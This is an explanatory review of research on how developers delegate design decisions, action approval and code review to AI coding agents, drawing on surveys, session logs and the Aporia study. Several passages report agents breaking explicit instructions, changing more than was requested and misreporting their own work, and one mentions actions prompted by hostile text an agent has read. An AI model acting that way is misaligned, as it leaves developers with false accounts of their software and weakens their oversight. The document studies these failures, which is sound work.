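# How developers delegate design decisions and review to AI coding assistants

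## What coding agents do and what a developer can hand to them

A coding assistant is any AI tool that helps a person write software. The simplest kind completes the line a programmer is typing. A coding agent takes on a whole task: it plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers who use agents write less code themselves and spend more time setting direction, tracking progress and evaluating output. A request for software almost never covers everything, so some design decisions fall to the agent. A design decision is a choice about how software behaves or is structured that the request left open and that could reasonably have gone another way. For example, if a developer asks for a search box and doesn't mention spelling mistakes, the agent will settle whether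 the search tolerates them. A developer who hands over a task usually hands over some design decisions too, and often part of the checking.

### From prompt to pull request

A coding agent combines a large language model with an ordinary program. The model only produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) demonstrates this with Ark, a small working agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. In each round, the program sends the model a set of fixed instructions, the task, and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a request for one tool, which might list files, read a file, search for text or run the project's tests. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model returns a request to finish or it reaches a limit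 on the number of rounds. In early versions the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened, so Valente added a rule to the fixed instructions that it must read a file before modifying it.

Commercial agents run the same loop for longer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, writes that an agent such as OpenAI's Codex might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user instead, for instance to report that it has added a file. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes much the same stopping rule for the company's agent, Claude Code, which stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Neither rule requires anyone else to agree that the work is complete.

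A developer can step in well before that point by writing a more specific prompt, which leaves fewer decisions to the agent. Developers can also put lasting rules for a project in a context file, which the agent reads automatically. This is safer than typing the rules into a long conversation, because the agent eventually compresses the conversation into a summary and can lose detailed early instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

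Next the agent reads the relevant code and, if the developer wants, writes a plan for the work before it edits anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, edits normally stay blocked until the user responds. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with changes. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. It is easy to change course at this stage because there is no code to discard.

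Then the agent edits files and runs commands. Agents have traditionally paused to get the developer's permission for such steps, which is called action approval. By late 2026 Claude Code's default was "auto mode", in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user sees few prompts. Auto mode also pushes the agent to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, so it presumably settles more ambiguities by guessing. The developer can still interrupt at any moment or type a correction, which the agent reads once its current tool calls finish. Claude Code has a built-in undo for file edits, but not for changes to a live database or any other remote system.

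After editing, the agent runs tests, reads the failures and edits again. When it stops, the developer has the model's summary of its work and a diff, which shows the lines the change actually adds and removes. If the developer is satisfied, the change goes into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how Copilot can now work on a branch, a separate line of the project, without opening a pull request. The developer can read the diff and ask for revisions until they want one. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the pull request, so someone else has to review the code before it merges.

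That colleague has a limited view. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* points out that decisions made while a developer works with an assistant on a local machine go unrecorded unless somebody commits them to the project. GitHub is promoting a product that keeps logs, but the observation is fair, because a diff shows the chosen option and seldom shows that there were others. Researchers sort the chances to intervene described here into control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Review comes last, when the most decisions are already in place.

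### From completing lines to "vibe coding"

Developers have been able to hand over this much only since about 2025. In June 2021, GitHub previewed Copilot, a tool built with OpenAI that suggested whole lines or functions as a programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). A year later, it opened Copilot to all individual developers for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). Each suggestion was small, and the programmer saw it where it would go in the code. According to Communications of the ACM, people began using ordinary language to program when ChatGPT arrived later in 2022. A developer could describe a problem and paste in the block of code that came back, but still decided where the code went and what it connected to. Agents such as Codex CLI, which OpenAI launched in April 2025, took over those decisions and also ran tests.

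In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an extreme form of delegation in a post on X. He called it "vibe coding", in which one can "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change, no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

People began using "vibe coding" for nearly everything they did with AI and code, and experienced programmers objected within weeks. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, kept the term for building software without reviewing the code the model wrote. His rule for serious work is to commit only code he could explain to somebody else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, makes the same distinction and uses "agentic programming" for letting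 a model write all the code while still reviewing it and caring about its structure. The term is most useful in the narrow sense of building software by prompting, with little or no reading of the code.

### An example: "let users export their data"

Suppose a small company sells a web application that sales teams use to keep customer records. A developer there opens an agent and types "let users export their data". Any competent agent could produce something that fits this request, but the request leaves at least the following open:

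| Left open | Reasonable answers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may export | Every user, or only the team's owner | Whether a departing salesperson can take the customer list |
| Which fields | What the user typed in, or everything on file, colleagues' notes included | Privacy, and whether the export is complete enough to be worth having |
| File format | CSV, which opens in a spreadsheet, or JSON, which suits other programs | Whether customers can use the file without help |
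| Immediate or queued | Build the file while the browser waits, or in the background with a link by email | Whether large accounts get a file or an error |
| How long files stay on the server | Until download, for a week, or indefinitely | How many spare copies of customer data lie in storage |
| New dependency | An outside library that writes the file, or code the project already has | Whether someone must keep one more library up to date |

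Even the word "their" is ambiguous, since it could mean the records a user entered or the records of the user's team. The agent can answer some of these questions by reading the code, such as whether the project already has a way to write CSV files. Others depend on the company's contracts, its customers and the law, and the answers may not be written down anywhere the agent can reach. Tests won't settle these questions either, because a test that checks whether a file arrives with the right number of rows will pass whether or not the person downloading it should have it.

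Suppose the agent gives two developers the same plan to add an export button for every user. The button will download all the team's records as CSV, using a new library to build the file on demand, and save a copy on the server.

One developer reads the agent's plan for an export feature and changes "every user" to team owners only. She excludes colleagues' private notes, moves the work to the background because some accounts are very large, and has the server delete files after seven days. She also removes the new library from the plan. She lets the agent choose the column order and button wording because she has no preference about either. When the diff arrives, she first reviews the permission check and the list of fields, then logs in as an ordinary user and tries to get the file. She notes her choices in the pull request so that her reviewer can disagree with them.

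The other developer glances at the plan and approves it. The tests pass, the summary describes a working export, and he opens a pull request, which a busy colleague approves. The feature works, but it also lets any salesperson export the whole customer list and leave with it, and the saved copies pile up because no one asked for them to be deleted.

Both developers delegated. Delegation means giving the agent a task or a decision, whether or not anyone checks the result. The first developer also supervised, which means directing and checking delegated work well enough to notice when it is wrong and change it. The second deferred, which means he accepted the agent's choices without forming a judgment of his own. If the agent had happened to propose an export for owners only, the feature would have been sound, but he would still have deferred. Deference can be reasonable when a mistake would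 do almost no harm, as in a throwaway script that copies one's own reading list, and Willison recommends vibe coding for low-stakes projects of about that kind.

### Writing, deciding and judging

The example also shows that a developer can delegate writing the code, deciding the design, or judging the result without delegating the other two, though they often go to the agent together. Someone who writes a two-page specification and merges whatever passes the tests keeps the design decisions but delegates most of the judging. Someone who types a five-word prompt and then studies every line of the diff delegates most of the design and keeps the judging, although by then the agent's choices are already in the code and may look like the natural ones. Karpathy's vibe coder keeps a little of both, since he says what he wants and tries the program out, but he judges only what shows on the screen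 and so would miss an overlong retention period for exported files.

Action approval checks whether a step is safe to take. It is easy to mistake for supervision, but it belongs to none of the categories above. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. The careless version of the export feature would probably trigger none of these conditions, because it consists of ordinary file edits. A person who approved each edit by hand could miss the problem too.

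The people who build an agent partly decide how much it leaves to its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can still be built to consult its user before every action. In these terms, the first developer made herself a collaborator by rewriting the plan, while the second was an approver in name only. Both had the same tool, so the framework explains what the product allows but not what people do with it.

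### Older research on automation

Engineers and psychologists were studying people who supervise automated systems decades before coding agents existed, and today's studies borrow from their work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, by Sheridan and Hennessy, defines supervisory control roughly as starting, monitoring and adjusting a system that otherwise runs automatically. An early treatment, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), dealt with remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. Park and colleagues needed seven stages for coding agents, including waiting, reviewing and fixing code by hand. They observe that Sheridan's machines mostly carried out instructions, whereas a coding agent has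 far more latitude in how to reach the goal.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who automate an industrial process because people are unreliable still leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. They also ask operators to monitor a machine that supposedly does the work better than they do. Meanwhile, the skills operators would need to take over fade from lack of use, so the most successful systems may require the most training. Developers reviewing a diff don't have to keep up with a running process as those operators did, but the point about fading skills still applies to anyone who must judge code after a long time without writing any.

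Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A developer is in much the same situation when they answer messages or start a second agent while the first one works.

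### What each kind of study can establish

Studies of how developers use agents rely on several methods, each with different strengths. Interviews can reveal reasons, such as why someone skipped a diff, but people can report only what they noticed and remember. Observation catches habits that nobody thinks to mention. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers think aloud for about 40 minutes while working on tasks from their own projects. The work was realistic, but no two people had the same task or code, and developers may check more than usual when researchers are watching. Surveys reach many more people and can show how common a practice or opinion is, as far as respondents know their own habits. Usage logs and repository data record what people did but not why. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, reports that users approve 97% of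 permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, and a log doesn't show whether the person read the command before approving it. An experiment can plant a known fault, so that approving it is clearly a mistake. Anthropic had an outside vendor run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of them refused. How often people would approve such commands at work is harder to say, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was also selling the automated alternative to manual approval.

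## How much developers hand over and how closely they watch

Coding agents have spread quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers said they used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. Some of that rise may be due to differences in who responded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also reports growth, with the share of GitHub projects showing coding agent activity more than doubling since late 2025.

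Counting users doesn't show how much each one delegates, since one developer may ask an agent to fix a typo while another asks for a whole feature. Researchers have asked developers how much independence they would accept from AI, asked how much they give it now, and studied recorded sessions, but the results don't fully agree.

### What developers say they would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Respondents answered in their own words. The researchers then worked out the most independence each person would tolerate for each task and placed it on a five-level scale:

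| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
| 2 | Makes suggestions | Decides and does the work |
| 3 | Does the work | Must approve the result before it takes effect |
| 4 | Decides and does the work | Can veto the result |
| 5 | Decides and does the work | Little or nothing |

The researchers place an action boundary between levels 2 and 3, where the AI starts producing the work instead of advising on it. They place a decision-making boundary between levels 3 and 4, where the developer's approval becomes optional.

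The 448 respondents gave 1,535 answers about particular tasks. In 74% of these, the highest level they would allow was 3 or lower, so the AI could at most do the work subject to approval. In 10% they allowed level 4, and in 16% level 5. Developers were mostly willing to let AI write code as long as they kept final approval.

However, sign-off can be weaker than it looks in the table. Both developers in the export example would be at level 3, including the one who approved the plan after a glance.

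Respondents were less willing to delegate design than coding. The median ceiling was level 3 for coding, testing and operations, but level 2 for design and planning and for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. One respondent said AI "can support but shouldn't lead" in design, because a mistake there can derail a whole project. Respondents were most willing to delegate testing, code review and security checks, where the odds of accepting a higher level were about 1.7 times those for development work, compared with 0.4 times for design and planning. In practice, though, design and coding are hard to separate, as in the export button example.

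Developers who felt more accountable for a task were also less likely to let AI produce the work at all. Those who identified strongly with a task were less likely to let AI decide without their approval, while those who found it demanding were more likely to. These associations were modest. A one-standard-deviation difference in the answers was associated with odds about a fifth higher or lower. Developers with more AI experience or more comfort with risk accepted greater AI autonomy, but years of programming made no detectable difference. Together, the measured factors accounted for only about 7% of the variation in what people would accept. Adding each respondent's general tendency to accept AI autonomy raised that to 49%, so much of the variation came from individual differences that the questionnaire didn't capture.

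These respondents were a fairly select group who had something to say about AI. The researchers emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses, then dropped 412 people whose written answers were too thin to classify and others who failed quality checks. Three language models assigned the levels by majority vote, and their labels closely matched those of researchers who checked a sample. About 8% of answers fell between two levels. The researchers counted these at the lower one, which may make the preference for sign-off look slightly stronger than it was.

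*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), by largely the same researchers, surveyed 860 Microsoft developers about the AI systems they wanted built. Most of the 22 systems that emerged would check work rather than produce it. Respondents wanted AI to act only within the authority it was explicitly given, show where its output came from, signal when it was uncertain, and have no more access than it needed. The researchers call this "bounded delegation". Both surveys record what developers want from the next few years, which may not match what they do when they are busy.

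### What developers say they do

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in 25 countries about their actual work over a recent month. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 development activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Ratings of 4 or 5 were most common for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least common for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). Planning was also near the bottom at Microsoft, although developers there were more willing to hand over security checks.

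Developers varied widely around these averages. Even for testing, 12% of respondents supervised the agent closely, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently. In a model the researchers fitted to the ratings, differences in how much autonomy developers gave the agent overall explained 27.6% of the variation, while average differences between activities explained just 2.1%.

The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern across activities. If one developer trusts agents with tests but not documentation, and another does the reverse, their differences cancel out in the averages and are counted in this remainder. So the result doesn't mean that developers treat all activities alike. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than a task's stakes, and that many agents reinforce this by setting permissions for a whole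 session or project. They didn't test this explanation, though their data are consistent with it.

Developers also sometimes chose to work without the agent. Of the respondents, 59% did so when it would be faster or easier, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the job themselves.

Once an agent was running, 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Fewer stepped in because it was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). Agents may attempt risky commands less often, so the lower figure doesn't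 show that developers worry less about them.

Most respondents wanted an agent to stop and check with them when changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%), two of the most popular choices. People tended to want check-ins where they had seen agents go wrong. Among those who had stepped in over a misunderstood task, 66% wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

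Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated this demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%). More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and those who found it hard to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to agree. Respondents who found supervision more demanding also tended to report lower job satisfaction and more self-doubt.

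When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, developers asked for more reliable work in 66% of the 175 usable answers. In 59%, they asked to be able to see what the agent does and why, limit what it can reach, or undo its mistakes.

### How closely developers look at actions before approving them

Developers review code after the agent has written it, and they can return to the diff later. When they approve an action, they have to predict what it will do, often while they are busy with something else. The action's effects may never appear in a diff. For example, a command can delete data, or an agent can expose a password by reading the wrong file.

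Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type. That figure is much higher partly because it counts anyone who gave such an answer to any of the seven questions.

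Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving their agents' actions. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could easily be chance, but with only about a hundred people in each group, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference. Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to let agents read secrets, access private data, change production settings, or run destructive commands without close review.

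Developers who gave agents more autonomy usually also approved their actions without close review more often. The researchers compared autonomy in each of the 11 activities with approval of each of the seven action types, and found this pattern in 48 of the 77 pairs. Developers who granted more autonomy didn't compensate by using more safeguards. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have struggled to review later the actions they had approved too quickly.

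Almost three quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code containing passwords. Surprisingly, 70% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Their odds of doing so were still about 2.8 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey.

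Wu and colleagues' results don't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because they asked everything at once and can't tell which came first. Developers who approve freely may run into more trouble and learn about incidents that way. Others may run several agents on complicated projects, and so both hear about more incidents and face more prompts than anyone could read. The analysis adjusts for frequency and length of use, but not for the number of prompts or the type of project. Some people also tick more boxes or give higher ratings throughout a questionnaire, which makes unrelated answers rise together. Only 46 respondents knew of no incidents.

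Wu and colleagues acknowledge that quick approval can be reasonable, rather than a lapse, for familiar or low-risk actions such as rerunning a project's tests. They also didn't ask about allowlists, which let developers approve some kinds of action in advance. Timing may also have affected the answers. Claude Code, which 79% of respondents used, made automatic checking the default for many subscribers on August 14, 2026, so some respondents may have seen few approval prompts during the month they described.

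Many Claude Code users had already stopped approving every action by August, when Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

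Developers who stop approving each step may not have given up much protection. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session. Developers can still supervise without approving each step if they check the plan and the result. But if they grant more autonomy because they assume approval prompts will catch mistakes, they are relying on a check they probably perform badly.

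### What developers keep for themselves

Ratings of autonomy don't show which decisions developers keep for themselves. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding out by watching people work. They surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, then observed 14 developers building a small web application with their own tools and interviewed each one afterwards.

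No two of the 14 participants kept the same set of tasks for themselves. They most often kept project setup, including the choice of outside packages. One participant did this by hand because Claude sometimes installed outdated versions, or versions that didn't exist. Participants also kept authentication, which establishes who a user is, and the design of data models and databases. One wrote the entire server side himself and let AI shape what users see. A lot of later code depends on choices like these, so it makes sense to keep them even if the agent usually gets them right. This evidence comes only from the sessions and interviews, because the survey asked which tasks developers delegated most, not which ones they refused to delegate.

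Experience didn't guarantee a good choice of what to delegate. One developer with more than 14 years of experience thought AI was best suited to laying out a new project's folders, but he then spent longer reorganising them than other participants had spent creating theirs by hand.

Participants in Latif and colleagues' study said that most of the effort they saved on writing code went into checking. Some went into planning, as participants wrote plans into project files and had the agent stop for approval after each phase. Teams also wrote shared context files so that agents would follow their conventions. Participants watched costs too, because developers pay for what an agent processes. They used cheaper models for routine work, and one accepted code he doubted, because discarding it would waste what he had already spent. "I'll fix the code later if there is any bug," he said. The researchers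 relied on descriptions rather than timings, so the study can't show how much time, if any, participants saved overall.

In the survey, only 25% of developers said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, while 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. About one in ten developers with up to seven years' experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with more, but there were just 41 people in the more experienced groups. Nearly everyone (99%) had at some time accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Careful readers reported this less often, although conscientious people may simply describe themselves more favourably on both questions.

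Partway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others who had typed hardly any of their code did too, because their teams' shared instructions had made the agent use structures they already knew. Three others couldn't find the relevant code. One of them had watched the agent closely enough to stop it when its reasoning went wrong, but he still couldn't locate a small bug in what it had built.

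The 14 developers came from the researchers' own network, and each built something small and new in about an hour or less. A developer working on an old banking system might well choose to make different decisions themselves, such as any that affect existing records.

### What recorded sessions show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, so its figures don't depend on anyone's memory. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn covers everything the agent does in response to one message.

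Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each step beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Users who turn off the prompts can no longer reject an action, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as the company notes. The data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so a user needed roughly five sessions a day to reach 750 before the February report. People who use an agent that heavily may have worked differently from the start.

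Not every interruption reflects careful monitoring. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions and found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. It will also be hard to extend the trend in automatic approval beyond August 2026, because automatic checking is now the default and a session without manual approval no longer shows that the developer chose to work that way.

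For its later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Messages from users whom the model rated as experts in the task set off about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices.

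The company concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This describes the typical session well, but many design decisions don't fit neatly into either category. Keeping exported files on the server for a week seems like an implementation detail, but it affects customers' privacy. A model reading transcripts may also leave that decision off its list if neither the user nor Claude mentioned it. The agent usually makes the decisions nobody mentions, so users' true share is probably lower than these percentages suggest.

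Outsiders can check some of this using sessions from public projects. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted in to a tool that records them. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed, and in 25% the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other help. The share in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. The researchers call these sessions vibe coding, but they measured who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it, so the label would also cover a session in which the developer studied every line and committed it unchanged.

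These developers interrupted Claude Code in roughly one turn in 20, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected its output, rejected it or reported a failure. These rates were similar even when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Developers also chose not to commit about 30% of what agents produced. They kept more of the agent's work when it wrote nearly all the code, which Baumann and colleagues say could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

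Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found that it paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often. The two groups of users differ, so the findings may not contradict each other, but the 3% figure is hard to reconcile with how many developers want a pause when instructions are ambiguous.

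In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what developers object to in 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of the same public data. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, with some episodes counted more than once. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons for stepping in.

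The method can find only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned to the agent. It misses bad design decisions that went unnoticed and problems that developers fixed by hand without telling the agent. In more than 90% of the episodes Tang and colleagues found, the log didn't show how the problem was resolved.

### Whether professionals stay in control

Huang and colleagues argue in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* that experienced developers control agents through planning and close supervision. There is fairly good evidence that they control the overall direction of the work. Developers say they want to sign off on results, and in recorded sessions they make most of the planning decisions and frequently correct the agent. The evidence that they control what happens within a task is much weaker. For example, a developer can reject three approaches and then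 accept a fourth without noticing that it stores customer data indefinitely.

It is also unclear how many of the people in these datasets are professional developers. Everyone in the Microsoft study was, but they described what they would accept in future. Only 53% of Wu and colleagues' respondents worked as software developers or engineers, and Claude Code's users include managers, lawyers and scientists. The developers in SWE-chat agreed to publish their sessions, so they may be unusually confident in how they work. Surveys of current users also leave out people who tried agents and gave up on them, some presumably because they wanted more control.

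Developers probably overstate how carefully they review code, because people like to appear careful. The half who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code may include some who do so less often than they think. For the same reason, if half of the respondents to an anonymous survey admit that they have approved code they didn't fully understand, the true share is unlikely to be much lower.

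Logs avoid that bias, but they show only how often developers objected, not how often they should have. A developer who pushes back on half of an agent's responses may be supervising it well, or may have written such vague requests that the agent makes mistakes that are obvious even at a casual look. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what was wrong with the code.

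## How design decisions pass to the agent

Developers can object only to choices they know about, and nothing in the usual workflow requires anyone to review the choices an agent made about details the request left out.

### From an open request to finished code

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "implicit assumptions" for design decisions that a model makes without telling the developer. Its main example is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, which keeps the user logged in. A typical answer takes fewer than a dozen lines and makes at least five such decisions. It stores passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method too weak for the job. Its tokens never expire. It keeps sessions in memory, so a restart logs everyone out. It also determines what happens after three failed attempts and how the program looks things up. A test that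 checks whether the right password gets a token will pass whatever the model decides on these points. A current agent may well choose something better than MD5, but the request still leaves that choice to the agent.

Even a textbook exercise leaves choices open. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code that returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair existed. In Wu's collection of 180 deliberately vague programming tasks, the code for each task contained between two and five assumptions like these, 3.8 on average. These are small programs, so the code for a whole feature in a real system probably contains more. Most were mundane. Assumptions about how to handle unexpected input appeared in 86% of tasks and assumptions about security in only 3%, although one bad security choice can matter more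 than all the rest.

If the developer asks for a plan, some of these choices appear in it, mixed in with many other details, such as which files the agent will edit and which tests it will run. A questionable choice reads as smoothly as a sound one. The developer can accept the plan with one keystroke, but to change it they have to spot the choice, think of an alternative, describe it and read a revised plan. Once the plan is accepted, the agent turns the choice into code, and later code builds on it. Developers who leave the planning to the agent also tend to get more work back at once. Anthropic found that each message set off about 16 actions in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

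In the export example, design decisions pass to the agent in three ways. The careful developer knowingly left the column order to the agent. The other developer approved "every user" without thinking about it, although it was written plainly in the plan. He never noticed the decision about how long to keep the files, because the plan included saving a copy but not deleting it.

Decisions that pass to the agent in different ways need different remedies. A shorter plan or a more attentive reader would help with a decision that someone approved without thought, but not with one that the plan never mentions. Some decisions are also easier for researchers to find than others. Developers can tell an interviewer what they chose to delegate, but finding a decision nobody noticed requires comparing what the developer believes about the software with what the code does.

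### The Aporia study

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*. They propose making each design decision a separate item that the programmer and the agent can both see. The agent asks questions to draw out decisions, the programmer can edit the answers at any time, and each answer is tied to tests of the finished code. Their prototype, Aporia, is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

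They explain the idea with an invented programmer, Nikos, who is building a website to manage papers submitted to a conference. He wants to restrict who can see what on each paper's page. An ordinary agent gives him a long plan, which says that authors won't see who reviewed their papers, to ensure a blind review process. That sounds right, so he accepts it. But the plan describes single-blind reviewing, in which reviewers still see the authors' names. Nikos would have wanted double-blind reviewing, which hides the names on both sides, and he never realises there was a choice.

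With Aporia, Nikos instead gets the question "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Because he stops to think about it, he remembers that he also wants to hide the authors' names, which the question doesn't mention. He answers yes and adds this in a comment. The scenario illustrates how the tool should work and is not one of the study's results.

Aporia shows five yes-or-no questions at a time, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into a list called the Decision Bank, where programmers can also add decisions that the questions didn't cover. The tool writes a set of tests for every decision and runs them while building the feature.

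The researchers recruited 14 programmers: six professional engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates. Each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code. The researchers varied the order of the tools and the tasks. Both tools ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a difference between models can't explain the results. The researchers deliberately left much of each task unspecified. One task was Nikos's access control problem. In the other, participants had to show conference organisers a ranked list of people eligible to review a paper.

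For Aporia, the researchers used its logs to count every answered question and every decision a participant added. For Claude Code, they split participants' messages and answers by hand into decisions of about the same size. Participants made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in response to a question. A tool that asks many more questions will collect many more answers, so this result is weaker than it looks. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions, and each click counted as a decision.

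After each task, participants described the rules they had built, without access to the code or the running website. To compare these descriptions with the code for the access control task, the researchers turned each one into a grid showing which of four kinds of user could see each of five kinds of information, then filled in the same grid from the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF of any paper because it had no access check on PDFs.

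| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the participant didn't describe | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The percentages equal about half a contradicted rule per person with Aporia and a little over one with Claude Code. After adjusting for task and order, the estimated reduction was 79%, though with so few people the data fit anything from 45% to 92%. The last row comes closest to counting decisions that nobody noticed, although people also leave out things they know. The difference in that row could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that Aporia's users held fewer false beliefs about their software, but much less evidence that they overlooked fewer choices.

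Participants' comments suggest that they overlooked some design decisions. Nine said Aporia raised points they hadn't considered. Seven began to doubt their design while filling in the survey about their Claude Code task, and one of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Some hadn't reflected on the design at all until the survey. Aporia's questions didn't noticeably add to participants' reported effort or frustration.

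It is unclear which part of Aporia helped. The tool automatically checked the code against each decision, whereas Claude Code wrote tests for only five participants, nearly always because they asked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from code that followed instructions better rather than from programmers who understood the code better. Participants rarely read the tests.

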